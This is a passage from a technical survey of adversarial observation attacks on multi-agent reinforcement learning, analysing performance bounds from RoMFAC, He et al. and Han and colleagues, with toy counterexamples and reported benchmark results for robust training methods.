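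The result for the driver is weak evidence of robustness, since a learned attack might have found harmful perturbations that the gradient attacks missed. Elsewhere in the benchmark, a gradient attack seems to have missed some. Under an L∞ budget, the ten-step attack left the DQN lander with 85 percent of its score and the one-step attack left it with 79 percent, although the ten-step attack searches the same perturbation set more thoroughly. The DQN and SAC figures aren't comparable. The lander's observation has eight features, so an L∞ budget of 0.05 permits an L2 length of 0.14, nearly three times the largest budget in the SAC test.

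Studies of robust training now tend to report the worst score over many attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tunes the settings of its learned attacks and reports the lowest score under any attack on each of four simulated robots. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robust Sarsa and two kinds of learned attacker separately for each policy. It uses far more attackers than earlier evaluations, which used 30, 50 or 216. A few attackers can easily miss a weakness because the outcome depends heavily on their training settings.

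Such tests take a lot of computation. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) used about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, nearly a year on a single processor, to test six training methods against learned attackers. That figure excludes the search for good training settings, in which candidate agents were screened against 20 randomly chosen attackers and only those that passed faced the full set.

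## A bound for each agent in a team

Theorem 5 covers a single agent and treats everything else as that agent's environment. In a team, an attacker may alter several agents' observations at once, and the value lost to a false observation then depends on what the other agents do. *RoMFAC* (Zhou and Liu, 2022; journal version 2023) extended the 2020 model to such attacks and proved a bound for each attacked agent. Its theorems hold for any perturbation sets, including L2 balls, but its experiments use the L∞ norm.

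### One attacker for each agent

Zhou and Liu call their model a state-adversarial stochastic game. It has N agents, each with its own reward function, and M of them are under attack. For each attacked agent j, a fixed rule vʲ(s) maps each true state s to one false observation in the agent's perturbation set Bʲ. The agents choose their actions independently of one another, given what they observe.

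When the agents have different rewards, it isn't obvious what "the worst perturbation" means, because a false observation that hurts one agent may help another. Zhou and Liu in effect give each attacked agent its own attacker. The rule v*ʲ must make agent j's value as low as possible while the other agents' perturbations stay fixed. If this holds for all M attacked agents at once, they call the set of rules the joint optimal adversarial perturbation. This is a Nash equilibrium among the attackers, meaning that no attacker can lower its agent's value further by changing only its own rule.

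Once the other attackers' rules are fixed, agent j's worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation like the one for a single agent:

Ṽʲ(s) = min over ŝʲ in Bʲ of Σₐ π(a | ŝʲ, v*⁻ʲ(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [Rʲ(s, a, s′) + γṼʲ(s′)]

Here v*⁻ʲ(s) denotes the false observations of the other attacked agents, and the agents that are not attacked see s itself. The minimum ranges over only agent j's false observation. For agent j, the misled teammates are part of the environment, so the single-agent theory applies.

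### What Theorem 4 bounds

Theorem 4 of *RoMFAC* compares agent j's value in two situations. In both, the other attacked agents see their false observations. Agent j sees the truth in one and a false observation in the other. The theorem states that

max over s of [Vʲ(others perturbed, j not) − Vʲ(others and j perturbed)] ≤ ζδⱼ, where ζ = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]R

and R is the largest absolute reward of agent j. Zhou and Liu write the distance on the right as one between two joint policies. Those policies differ only in agent j's part, however, so the distance equals δⱼ, the largest total variation distance between agent j's own action distributions on true and false observations. The constant ζ has the same form as the one in Theorem 5 and lacks the same factor. A game with one agent is a special case, so the two-state counterexample from the previous section applies here too. The corrected constant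 is 2R/(1−γ)².

The left-hand side is the extra loss to agent j from perturbing its observations when its teammates are already misled. The total gap would be measured from a team with true observations, so it would also include what agent j loses because its teammates are misled. The theorem doesn't cover agents outside the attack, although they can also lose reward when a teammate is misled. Zhou and Liu take the theorem to mean that values change little as long as action distributions change little. That is correct for one agent's perturbation at a time, but extending it to the whole team requires a further argument.

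### Two agents and two sites

An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. In every round, a coin toss selects one of two sites, and both agents observe the result as a 0 or a 1. Each agent goes to the site matching the number it sees, but the attacker can show either agent the wrong number. The table gives the team's value with γ = 0.9 under three rules for earning 1 point per round.

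| The team earns 1 point if | Neither agent misled | One misled | Both misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| both agents are at the same site | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| both agents are at the named site | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| at least one agent is at the named site | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the same-site rule, misleading one agent destroys the reward, but misleading both restores it. An attacker that chooses each agent's perturbation as if the other agent saw the truth will mislead both, because each perturbation looks fully effective by itself, and the team will lose nothing. A joint attack would mislead only one agent and reduce the value to 0. In the corridor, by contrast, misleading the second robot restored only part of the reward.

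Theorem 4 does not capture the team's whole loss when the rule requires both agents to be at the named site. If both agents are misled, correcting one agent's observation gains nothing, because the other is still at the wrong site. The loss that the theorem bounds is therefore zero for each agent, and so is the sum over agents, although the team has lost all 10 points.

If one agent at the named site is enough, misleading either agent alone has no effect, so an attacker that considers one agent at a time finds no useful attack. The choice of norm also matters under this rule. Two false numbers have a joint L2 length of √2, so the team is safe under a joint L2 budget of 1, which permits only one of them, but loses everything under a joint L∞ budget of 1, which permits both.

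Zhu and colleagues compare separate and joint attacks in a proposition about safety costs. The best joint attack achieves at least the value of the best independent attack plus an interaction term, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. If that term isn't negative, joint optimization can't be worse. For lost reward under the same-site rule, the separate effects add up to 2 points per round and the interaction is −2, so the proposition guarantees the joint attacker nothing, although a joint attacker can destroy 1 point. The case for joint optimization doesn't depend on the sign of the interaction, because a joint search can always consider the combination that separate searches would have produced.

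An attack can also aim explicitly to make agents disagree about what they observe. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) gives the example of two agents that must intercept a moving target and miss it because each sees it in a different place. In one of the paper's attacks, the attacker reads the agents' observations but knows neither their policies nor their actions. The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then looks for perturbations within an L∞ budget that maximize the prediction error. In several tasks, this attack did at least as much damage as one that imitates the agents' policies, which requires more information. Another attack, for an attacker who can't read the observations, pushes them in mutually perpendicular directions. Opposite directions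 would separate two agents' observations better, but three or more directions can't all be opposite to one another.

### Uniqueness and existence

Zhou and Liu prove that the Bellman equation for agent j has a unique solution, because each application of its right-hand side shrinks errors by a factor of γ (a contraction). That solution is a value, and several perturbations may achieve it, so their conclusion that the joint optimal perturbation is also unique doesn't follow. Several perturbations can be optimal even with a single attacked agent. In the corridor, every false reading between 5.0 and 5.3 metres sends robot 1 the same wrong way.

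With several attacked agents, even the value may not be unique, because the contraction assumes that the other agents' perturbations are fixed. In the site game under the same-site rule, misleading either agent alone meets Zhou and Liu's definition. When one agent at the named site is enough, misleading both agents meets the definition and gives a value of 0. Leaving both alone also meets it, since neither attacker can do any damage by itself, and the value is then 10. A perturbation can therefore be "joint optimal" in this sense and do no damage, even when another would do severe damage.

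If the agents have different rewards, there may be no joint optimal perturbation. Suppose agent 1 earns a point when the two agents are at the same site, and agent 2 earns a point when they are apart. Agent 1's attacker wants them apart, and agent 2's attacker wants them together. Wherever the agents end up in a given state, one attacker would do better by changing its perturbation. Zhou and Liu define a perturbation as a deterministic function of the state, so no pair of perturbations is stable here.

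Random perturbations solve the problem in this example. If each attacker shows the wrong number half of the time, neither can gain by changing its rule, and each agent has a value of 5. When there are finitely many states and permitted observations, a theorem on stochastic games by Fink (1964) guarantees that the attackers' game has an equilibrium in random rules. Zhou and Liu cite the theorem for the agents' own game. An L2 ball contains infinitely many observations, so guaranteeing an equilibrium there requires further conditions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, by He et al., gives conditions for a related game in which the agents also choose their policies. The next section discusses whether the agents have an equilibrium of their own under attack, which Zhou and Liu's Theorem 3 shows is not the case in some games.

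The problem is simpler when the team shares one reward. A single adversary can then choose all the false observations jointly from the product of the agents' perturbation sets. Its task is the decision process of the 2020 paper, with the joint policy in place of the single agent's policy. The worst-case value is unique, and in a finite game a deterministic attack achieves it. But the adversary must minimize over all the false observations together, because minimizing over one at a time can end at the harmless solution.

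Zhou and Liu use the uniqueness claim to argue that the loss function in their training method converges. The loss takes a maximum over permitted observations, which is well defined even if several observations achieve it. Neither the contraction nor uniqueness would establish whether training a neural network on this loss converges.

### Replacing one observation at a time

A bound on the total gap can start from the clean team and introduce the false observations one by one. Number the attacked agents from 1 to m, and let Vₖ be the value when agents 1 to k see false observations and all the others see the truth. V₀ then belongs to the clean team and Vₘ to the fully attacked one, and

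V₀ − Vₘ = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (Vₘ₋₁ − Vₘ)

Each bracket changes the observations of just one agent. The reasoning behind Theorem 4 works for any fixed perturbations of the others, so each bracket is at most 2Rδₖ/(1−γ)², and the total gap is at most

2R(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ)/(1−γ)²

The bound holds for any joint perturbation within the sets, so an optimal one need not exist. If the agents have separate rewards, the bound also holds for each agent's own value, including agents that aren't attacked, with R as that agent's largest absolute reward. It grows in proportion to the number of attacked agents, while Zhu and colleagues' bound on safety costs grows with the square of that number.

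The coupling argument from the previous section gives a tighter result. It pairs each agent's action on the true observation with one on the false observation, so that the two agree with probability at least 1−δᵢ. Since the agents choose independently, all of them agree with probability at least Π(1−δᵢ), the product over the attacked agents. Hence

joint total variation distance ≤ 1 − Π(1−δᵢ) ≤ Σδᵢ

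For two agents, the middle expression is δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₁δ₂. Kontorovich (2024) starts from this form in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*. The simpler bound by the sum follows because two joint actions can differ only if at least one agent's action differs. *Computing the partition function of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is hard on average* (2018), a paper on magnetic systems, proves the bound this way.

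Inserting the joint distance into the coupling bound for a single agent gives a bound on the total gap. The next table assumes that every agent is under attack, each with a distance of 0.01, and that R = 1.

| Agents | Joint distance at most | Gap at most, γ = 0.9 (largest possible: 20) | Gap at most, γ = 0.99 (largest possible: 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 1.8 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 6.8 | 167 |
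| 64 | 0.47 | 18.0 | 198 |

If each of 64 agents changes its behaviour by an amount that would be barely noticeable in one agent, the bound guarantees almost nothing. To limit the gap to 10 percent of its largest possible value at γ = 0.99, each of the 64 agents would need a distance of no more than about 0.000017.

The norm affects these figures through the distances δᵢ. Suppose an agent's distance is proportional to the L2 length of its perturbation and reaches 0.01 at length ε. If each of 64 agents has its own L2 budget of ε, the distances add up to 0.64. If the whole team shares one L2 budget of ε, the sum is largest under an even split, which gives each agent ε/8 and a total distance of 0.08. Sharing an L2 budget therefore makes the sum grow as √n instead of n, while sharing an L∞ budget does not slow its growth.

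The bound requires the agents to choose independently. Suppose two agents use a shared coin toss to pick a site, so that they always meet, and a false observation makes agent 1 interpret the coin the other way round. Agent 1 still visits each site half of the time, so its distance is zero, but the two agents never meet.

### When the joint distance is smaller

Kontorovich shows that the product bound is exact when each agent never takes a certain action on the true observation but takes it with probability δ on the false one. A well-trained team whose agents almost always choose the same action comes close to this case. The joint distance is much smaller when each agent chooses between two actions almost at random, taking one of them with probability ½ + δ/2 on the true observation and ½ − δ/2 on the false one. It is then at most √n · δ, which for 64 agents with δ = 0.01 is 0.08 instead of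 0.47. Since the individual distances are the same in both teams, any formula based on those distances alone gives both teams the same bound.

*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that uses the full action probabilities to approximate the joint distance to within a constant factor. Each agent's score is the difference between an action's two probabilities divided by their sum, where the action is drawn at random from the average of the agent's two distributions. The formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared scores, averages it over the random draws, and caps the average at 1. For the two teams of 64, it gives about 0.32 and 0.08, while the true distances are 0.47 and 0.064. Calculating the distance exactly is intractable in general, even for agents with two actions, but efficient algorithms can approximate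 it.

Teams with continuous actions often use Gaussian policies, whose joint distance also grows roughly with √n while it is small. If 64 agents with fixed action noise each have a distance of 0.01, their joint distance is 0.080. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, prove a bound on the total gap of a team from a clean start that applies to such policies. It uses the KL divergence:

gap ≤ √(2n) · R/(1−γ)² · √(largest ΣKLᵢ)

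The proof by Guo and colleagues bounds the joint distance by the sum of the agents' distances, bounds each of these by √(KLᵢ/2), and then applies a general inequality for sums of square roots. That last step introduces an avoidable factor of √n. When the agents choose independently, their KL divergences add, so applying the inequality between total variation and KL divergence directly to the whole team gives √(ΣKLᵢ/2). For the 64 Gaussian agents, this bounds the joint distance by 0.10, while the proof by Guo and colleagues gives 0.80. Apart from the extra √n, their constant agrees with the corrected version of Theorem 5.

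The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it can't justify attacking a team by maximizing the sum of the divergences, although Guo and colleagues regard it as a reason to do so. Under the same-site rule, misleading both agents produces the largest possible change but doesn't lower the team's reward. Their measurements also give this attack little support. In a pursuit task with three attacked agents and an L∞ budget of 0.02, random noise lowered the average reward from 194.7 to 180.6. Their gradient attack on the observations, which puts 99 percent of its weight on the change in actions, only lowered it to 189.2. It also changed the actions less than the noise did, so the search failed even at its own objective.

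### Weighting each agent by its influence

The joint distance counts a wrong action by any agent equally. A finer bound weights each agent's distance by how much that agent can affect the outcome. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the team takes the joint action a in state s and then follows its policy without attack. Let Mₖ be the most that agent k can change Q by switching its own action while the state and the other agents' actions stay the same.

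The identity from Achiam and colleagues expresses the total gap as a discounted sum over the states that the attacked team visits. Each state contributes the difference between the average of Q under the true joint policy and its average under the attacked one. This difference, too, splits into steps that replace one agent's action distribution at a time. A step that replaces agent k's distribution changes the average of Q by at most δₖMₖ, so

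total gap ≤ (δ₁M₁ + δ₂M₂ + … + δₘMₘ)/(1−γ)

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar decomposition for training. It splits the advantage of a joint action into contributions by one agent after another, which lets the agents update their policies in turn. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives a bound of a related form for learning agents. Over H steps, a player's action values change by at most 2H² times the sum of all the players' policy changes, with no separate weights for the players.

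The weights matter most in large teams. Suppose none of 64 agents can change Q by more than 0.1 on its own. With a distance of 0.01 for each agent and γ = 0.99, the weighted bound on the gap is 64 × 0.01 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 6.4, compared with 198 from the joint distance. If each agent's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the team size n grows, the weighted bound doesn't grow. But an agent whose mistake ruins the whole task keeps its full weight however many teammates it has.

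The bound still does not account for cancellation. Under the same-site rule, each agent can change Q by 1 point. With one misled agent, the bound is 10, which is exact. With two misled agents, the bound is 20, but the optimal adversary can destroy only 10, and misleading both agents destroys nothing because their effects cancel. As with a single agent, the influences Mₖ are also unknown in large tasks.

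### Training with an action loss

Zhou and Liu developed their training method for mean-field actor-critic (MFAC), an algorithm for very large teams. Each agent's critic estimates the value of its own action together with the average of its neighbours' actions, rather than tracking each neighbour separately. The agent's policy takes the state and the previous average as inputs. The attack doesn't change that average directly, but misled neighbours change it through their actions, so the attack can also affect agents whose observations are true. The bounds still hold if the state includes the previous average.

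The method adds a penalty, the *action loss*, to each agent's ordinary training objective. Let z be the agent's most probable action on the true observation. The action loss is the largest value of

−ln π(z | ŝ)

over the permitted false observations ŝ. It is small if the agent still chooses z with high probability whatever the attacker shows it. During training, a projected gradient attack searches for the worst ŝ. It starts from the true observation and repeatedly moves every feature a small step in the direction that increases the loss, clipping the result to the L∞ budget.

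The action loss has a simple relation to the total bound, which Zhou and Liu don't derive. If agent i's true maximum loss is ℓᵢ, it chooses z with probability at least e^(−ℓᵢ) on both the true and the false observation. Its distance δᵢ is therefore at most 1 − e^(−ℓᵢ), and for independent agents the joint distance is at most

1 − e^(−Σℓᵢ)

The agent from the first section goes left with probability 0.9 on the true reading and 0.6 on the false one, so its loss on the false reading is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. If this is the worst permitted reading, the bound on the agent's distance is 0.4, and the true distance is 0.3. But the gradient search may miss the maximum, so the loss computed in training doesn't certify anything.

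The action loss also penalizes randomness. An agent that ignores its observations and always goes left with probability 0.6 has the same loss of 0.51, even though no attack can affect it. The regularizer of Zhang and colleagues, which compares the action distributions with and without an attack, would not penalize this agent. Zhou and Liu's method therefore pushes agents to act less randomly, as well as more consistently under attack.

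Too large a weight on the action loss makes training unstable, and too small a weight has no effect. Zhou and Liu first train the team with a weight of zero until its performance settles. Then, in each of several loops, they raise the weight linearly from zero to a maximum, hold it there until the loop ends, then reset it to zero. They argue that the repeated restarts let the agents find new behaviour while becoming more robust. They keep the perturbation budget fixed throughout, whereas earlier methods usually fixed the weight and increased the budget.

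### Battle and pursuit

Zhou and Liu tested the method in two grid-world games. In the battle game, two teams of 64 agents fight, and an agent earns 5 points for a kill, plus smaller rewards and penalties. In the pursuit game, 32 predators hunt 64 prey, and a predator earns 1 point each time it attacks one. The opponents and the prey used a different algorithm, and the attack did not alter their observations. The attack was a projected gradient search with 10 steps and an L∞ budget of 0.075 for each attacked agent at each time step. Each result is an average over 50 test rounds of at most 400 time steps.

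| Agents attacked (L∞, ε = 0.075) | Battle: win rate, undefended | Battle: team reward, undefended | Battle: team reward, defended | Pursuit: team reward, undefended | Pursuit: team reward, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 294 | 320 | 3,674 | 3,845 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 280 | 317 | 3,012 | 3,816 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 250 | 313 | 2,356 | 3,725 |
| 32 | 0 | 185 | 315 | 1,089 | 3,714 |
| 48 | 0 | 152 | 309 | – | – |
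| 64 | 0 | 102 | 308 | – | – |

With half of its agents under attack, the undefended battle team never won. Its agents began to strike at empty squares, and their kills fell from about 62 to 42. With all 64 agents under attack, their kills fell to 26. In the pursuit game, the predators stopped surrounding their prey and scattered. With every agent under attack, the defended battle team lost less than 4 percent of its reward and still won 90 percent of its battles.

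Zhou and Liu also report pursuit results for 48 and 64 attacked agents, although there are only 32 predators. The undefended team scored 979 and 1,000 in those tests, close to the 1,089 for 32 attacked predators, so all three scores may come from the same attack on the whole team.

In the pursuit game, each attacked predator added almost the same loss. The undefended team lost about 83 points per attacked predator with 8 under attack, 82 with 16 and 81 with 32. A predator earned about 115 points without an attack, so a misled one seems to lose most of its own contribution and do little further harm to the others. The weighted bound, which has a separate term for each agent, allows for this pattern. In the battle game, the loss per attacked agent varied more, from 1.8 points with 8 under attack to 3.4 with 32.

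The losses may be additive partly because of how the attack works. As Zhou and Liu describe it, the gradient search uses one agent's policy at a time and tries to move that agent away from its preferred action. It doesn't use the team's reward, plan ahead or coordinate the agents' false observations. Zhou and Liu justify their training objective by saying that the worst case is an attack on every agent, but in the site game with the same-site rule, attacking every agent achieves nothing. The defended team's worst-case reward is therefore at most 308 points. The defended agents also trained against this type of gradient attack, so the test was easier for them than one with a learned attack would have been.

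Comparisons with other training methods suggest that both the action-loss schedule and the number of loops matter. With all 64 battle agents under attack, the single-loop version earned 275 points and won 26 percent of its battles. A version with a fixed weight and a growing budget, the usual schedule, earned 266 points and won 24 percent. Using three loops of the growing budget raised the score to 275 points but left the win rate at 24 percent. More loops may also mean more training, but this can't explain the whole advantage of Zhou and Liu's method, since the growing-budget version also had three loops. Without any attack, that three-loop version won only 30 percent of its battles, fewer than the undefended team, while Zhou and Liu's team won all 50.

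## Whether a best policy against the attacker exists

A training method such as Zhou and Liu's searches for a joint policy that performs well under attack, but a best one may not exist. Han and colleagues showed that when agents act on false observations, sometimes no policy is best in the usual sense. They proposed a weaker goal that can always be attained in finite games. He et al. published a theorem that an equilibrium exists under five conditions, but a simple game that meets all five has no equilibrium. Neither paper specifies a norm, so their arguments cover both L2 and L∞ balls.

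### One adversary for each agent

In Han and colleagues' *state-adversarial Markov game*, n agents share one reward r(s, a). Each agent i has its own adversary, which observes the true state s and shows the agent a false state ŝⁱ from a perturbation set. All the adversaries try to minimize the team's reward, so their interests never conflict, unlike in Zhou and Liu's game, where separate rewards make conflict possible.

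For a fixed joint policy, the adversaries together face the same kind of decision process as the attacker of a single agent, except that their action is a list of false states, ŝ = (ŝ¹, …, ŝⁿ), one for each agent. In a finite game, an optimal deterministic adversary therefore always exists. The adversaries can follow its rule without communicating, because each sees the true state and can look up its own entry in the list, so together they can do as much damage as a single attacker who controls every observation.

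### Why no joint policy may be best from every state

An ordinary decision process has a policy that is best from every state because the choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another. The attacker can also choose independently in each state, but the agents can't. If the attacker shows them the same false state in two different true states, the agents must respond the same way in both, even if the right action in one is wrong in the other.

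Zhang and colleagues found that a single agent may have no optimal policy under attack. Han and colleagues extended the result to teams with a counterexample that compares two joint policies. Under the optimal adversary, one policy has a value of 0 from one state and 100 from another, while the other has a value of 50 from both, so neither policy is better from both states.

A small game with the same rewards as a two-player game by He et al. reproduces these numbers. Each player chooses action 0 or 1, and the players earn 1 point if their actions match in state s₀ or differ in state s₁. In He et al.'s version the state switches after each success, but here it never changes. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show either state to either player, so no norm is involved.

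| Joint policy | Value from s₀ | Value from s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always chooses 1, player 2 chooses 1 on seeing s₀ and 0 on seeing s₁; no attack | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 |
| Both always choose 1, under attack | 100 | 0 |
| One always chooses 1, the other always 0, under attack | 0 | 100 |
| Both toss fair coins, under attack | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best from both states. Suppose the attacker always shows both players s₀. Their actions then match with the same probability q in either state, which gives a value of 100q from s₀ and 100(1−q) from s₁. The optimal adversary does at least as much damage, so the two worst-case values of any joint policy add up to at most 100. The third and fourth policies in the table each achieve 100 from a different state, so a policy that is best from both would need values that add up to 200.

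The conflict arises only if the attacker can make two states look alike. If the attacker may show any point in the observation space, an L2 budget of ε lets it do this for any two states at most 2ε apart in Euclidean distance, by showing their midpoint. An L∞ budget of ε lets it do this for any two states that differ by at most 2ε in each feature, so with d features the states can be up to 2ε√d apart in Euclidean distance. With 18 features and ε = 0.5, the maximum distance is 1.0 under L2 and about 4.2 under L∞.

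### Robust Nash equilibria

A *robust Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy and a set of attackers' rules such that, from every state, no agent can raise its value by changing only its own policy, and no attacker can lower its agent's value by changing only its own rule. For a team, this requires less of the agents than being best from every state, because several agents might still raise the team's value by changing their policies together.

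In the matching game, two players who toss fair coins are in equilibrium, because each player's coin keeps the probability of a match at one half whatever the other does. Han and colleagues argue that a robust Nash equilibrium doesn't always exist either. Their game isn't a valid counterexample, because two agents that toss fair coins in it also satisfy their definition of a robust Nash equilibrium.

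The conclusion that an equilibrium may not exist is still correct, as a game with one agent shows. The agent earns 1 point per step for going left in the left state or right in the right state. The state never changes, but the attacker can show the agent either one. If the agent always goes left, it earns 100 in total from the left state whatever the attacker does, so its equilibrium value there must be 100. By the same reasoning, its value from the right state must also be 100. But to earn 100 from the left state against every attack, the agent must go left on both observations, and it then earns nothing from the right state. Allowing random policies and random attacks doesn't create an equilibrium. Adding teammates whose actions have no effect turns this into a team game without an equilibrium.

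Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be worthless. This can happen under the previous section's rule that both agents must be at the named site, if the site never changes. If the attackers always name the wrong site and both agents go where their observations point, the team earns nothing. Neither agent can improve the result alone, because its teammate would still be at the wrong site, so this is an equilibrium with a value of 0 from both states. Two agents that ignore their observations and always go left would earn 100 from one of the states.

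### The robust agent policy

Han and colleagues' replacement is the *robust agent policy*, which maximizes the worst-case value averaged over starting states:

maximize over π: Σₛ μ(s) Ṽ(s)

Here μ(s) is the probability that the game starts in state s, and Ṽ(s) is the value of π under its optimal adversary. Averaging gives each policy a single number instead of one value per state, so any two policies can be compared.

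If the matching game starts in s₀ with probability 0.7, the best possible average is 70, which the players achieve by always choosing action 1. Tossing coins gives an average of 50. If both starting states are equally likely, the last three policies in the table each average 50.

The robust agent policy therefore depends on how often each starting state occurs, and it can leave the players with nothing from a rare one. In the example, they earn nothing from s₁, which occurs 30 percent of the time. A designer who cares most about the worst starting state would prefer the coins, which guarantee 50 from either starting state.

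Han and colleagues prove that a robust agent policy exists whenever the game has finitely many states and actions. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. A joint policy is a finite table of probabilities. The set of all such tables is closed and bounded.
2. Against any fixed attacker, the value changes continuously with the entries of the table. If no joint action distribution changes by more than δ in total variation distance, the value changes by at most 2Rδ/(1−γ)², by the corrected form of the 2020 bound.
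3. The attacker has only finitely many deterministic rules, and one of them is optimal. The worst-case value is the minimum of finitely many continuous functions, so it is continuous too, and so is its average over starting states. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum.

The choice of norm does not affect the proof, because the norm only determines which states belong to each perturbation set. The same steps show that some policy maximizes the value from the worst starting state. With continuous observations, however, a policy is not a finite table, and the first step fails without further restrictions on the policies.

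The proof doesn't provide a practical way to find the policy. The usual Bellman recursion chooses the best action separately in each state, which agents with false observations can't do. Han and colleagues therefore use gradient-based training to search for a good policy, but it may not find the best one.

### Five conditions for an equilibrium

He et al. call their model a *Markov game with state perturbation adversaries*. Each agent again has its own adversary, but the agents may have separate rewards, in which case each adversary tries to lower only its own agent's reward. The adversary picks an action b, and a perturbation function f turns the true state and this action into the false state f(s, b). He et al. look for what they call a *robust equilibrium*, which matches the definition of a robust Nash equilibrium given above. They state that one exists, possibly with random policies,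 under five conditions:

1. Rewards are bounded.
2. There are finitely many states, agent actions and adversary actions.
3. The transition probabilities and the reward functions don't change over time.
4. For each fixed true state, f is a bijection, so each adversary action produces a different false state and every permitted false state has an action that produces it.
5. All agents share one reward function.

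The perturbation set is a ball of radius ε around the true state. He et al. do not specify the radius or the distance in their theorem, but they mention norms as the usual choice of distance. They place no limit on the attacker in their two-player game, and they set ε to 0.5 in their larger experiments without naming the norm.

The left-right game with one agent meets all five conditions. Its rewards are 0 or 1, it has two states, and the attacker's two actions, "leave the observation alone" and "swap it", always produce different false states. He et al. treat a single agent as a special case of their model, so the theorem implies that this game has an equilibrium. The game has no equilibrium, so the theorem is false as stated.

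The error comes from how the proof combines solutions for different true states. For each true state, He et al. construct a separate zero-sum game in which one player chooses the false observations and the other, who stands for the whole team, then chooses the joint action. Each of these finite games has an equilibrium. He et al. then combine the solutions into a single policy π(a | ŝ) that depends only on the false observations. In the left-right game, the solutions are to go left in the left state and right in the right state, whatever the observation. No policy that depends only on the observation can do both.

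The two papers' results are therefore compatible only if they are about different kinds of agents. He et al.'s construction works for agents whose response may vary with the true state, while Han and colleagues' non-existence results concern agents that see only the false state. But agents that can respond to the true state would be immune to the attack. In He et al.'s two-player game, they would earn 100, the same as without an attack, by matching in s₀ and mismatching in s₁. He et al. report an equilibrium in which both players toss coins, which gives 50. This is an equilibrium for players who see only false states, but it exists because of this game's rewards, not because of the five conditions.

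The fourth condition does not reconcile the results. He et al. write that it makes every deterministic attacker permute the states, so that no two true states look the same. But the condition applies to one true state at a time, so it doesn't rule out an attacker that always shows s₀. In the two-player game, this attacker leaves the observation alone in s₀ and swaps it in s₁. If the agents knew which fixed permutation an attacker used, they could translate each false state back into the true one and play their original policy. But even an attacker restricted to permutations can choose which one to use, and in the left-right game that is enough to rule out an equilibrium.

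Later work relies on the theorem. For example, *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) repeats the existence claim and the reduction to a two-player zero-sum game.

He et al. also developed a way to find an equilibrium using a version of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state. Their convergence proof assumes that the game solved at each training step has an equilibrium. In the two-player game, the total discounted reward settled at 49.99 after about 7,000 steps, close to the theoretical value of 50. The learned policy kept its reward however often the adversaries changed the observations, while the reward of players trained for true observations fell steadily as the changes became more frequent.

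This method needs a separate table for each agent, with an entry for every combination of a state, the agents' actions and the adversaries' actions. With six agents, six adversaries and five actions each, every table has 5¹², or about 244 million, entries per state. For larger games, He et al. replaced the tables with neural networks.

### Agents that remember

The results so far assume that an agent's policy depends only on its current observation. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) studies a single agent that can also use past observations. Such an agent may earn more reward than any agent without memory, because it can detect patterns in the sequence of false observations. The paper gives the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria with history-dependent policies.

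Memory of rewards would help even more in the matching game with a permanent state. Both players could choose action 1 in the first round. If they earn a point, the state is s₀, and otherwise it is s₁, so from the second round on they can play correctly regardless of what the attacker shows them. This policy has a value of 100 from s₀ and 99 from s₁. If the players instead choose different actions from each other in the first round, the values are 99 and 100. No policy is best from both states even with memory, but the players now need to give up at most 1 point in either state, instead of 100.

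He et al. extend their theorem to policies that use a fixed number of recent observations. The extended proof has the same gap because it still solves a separate game for each true history. Their experiments suggest that memory is useful, however. They trained agents with and without access to the three previous time steps in five tasks from the particle world, a set of simple two-dimensional games. The agents with memory scored higher on average in all five, although the gains were often small. In cooperative navigation, where agents must cover landmarks without colliding, the average reward rose from −210.4 to −208.2. In physical deception, where two agents hide from an opponent which landmark is their target, it rose from 5.7 to 7.7.

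### Results in the particle world

Han and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic (RMA3C), trains the agents together with adversaries that perturb their observations. The agents learn to raise the team's expected reward while the adversaries learn to lower it, so the training imitates the maximum and minimum in the definition of the robust agent policy.

The experiments compared RMA3C with standard methods in the particle world under an L∞ budget of 1.0. This is a large budget, since agents and landmarks start at coordinates between −1 and 1. In the usual version of cooperative navigation with three agents, each observation has 18 numbers, so a perturbation to one agent's observation can have an L2 length of up to about 4.2. The results therefore don't show how the agents would perform under an L2 budget of 1.0.

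MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), one of the standard methods, trains a separate policy for each agent using a critic that takes all the agents' observations and actions as input. In cooperative navigation, rewards are negative because they fall as the distance between agents and landmarks grows. MADDPG scored −389 in this task without any disturbance, −488 under random noise and −538 under the trained adversary. RMA3C scored −390 under random noise and −401 under the trained adversary. These scores are averages over 2,000 episodes and 10 runs.

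The trained adversary lowered MADDPG's score by 149 points, about 50% more than the 99 points lost to random noise. Under this adversary, RMA3C scored only 12 points less than MADDPG did without any disturbance.

However, Han and colleagues trained the adversary against RMA3C's own agents, during RMA3C's training, and then used it on the other methods as well. An adversary trained against MADDPG could presumably do more damage, so MADDPG's worst case is probably worse than its score of −538. RMA3C's score of −401 isn't a worst case either, since a new adversary trained against the finished agents might find weaknesses that the first one missed. The experiment therefore shows only that RMA3C protects its agents against the adversary they trained with.

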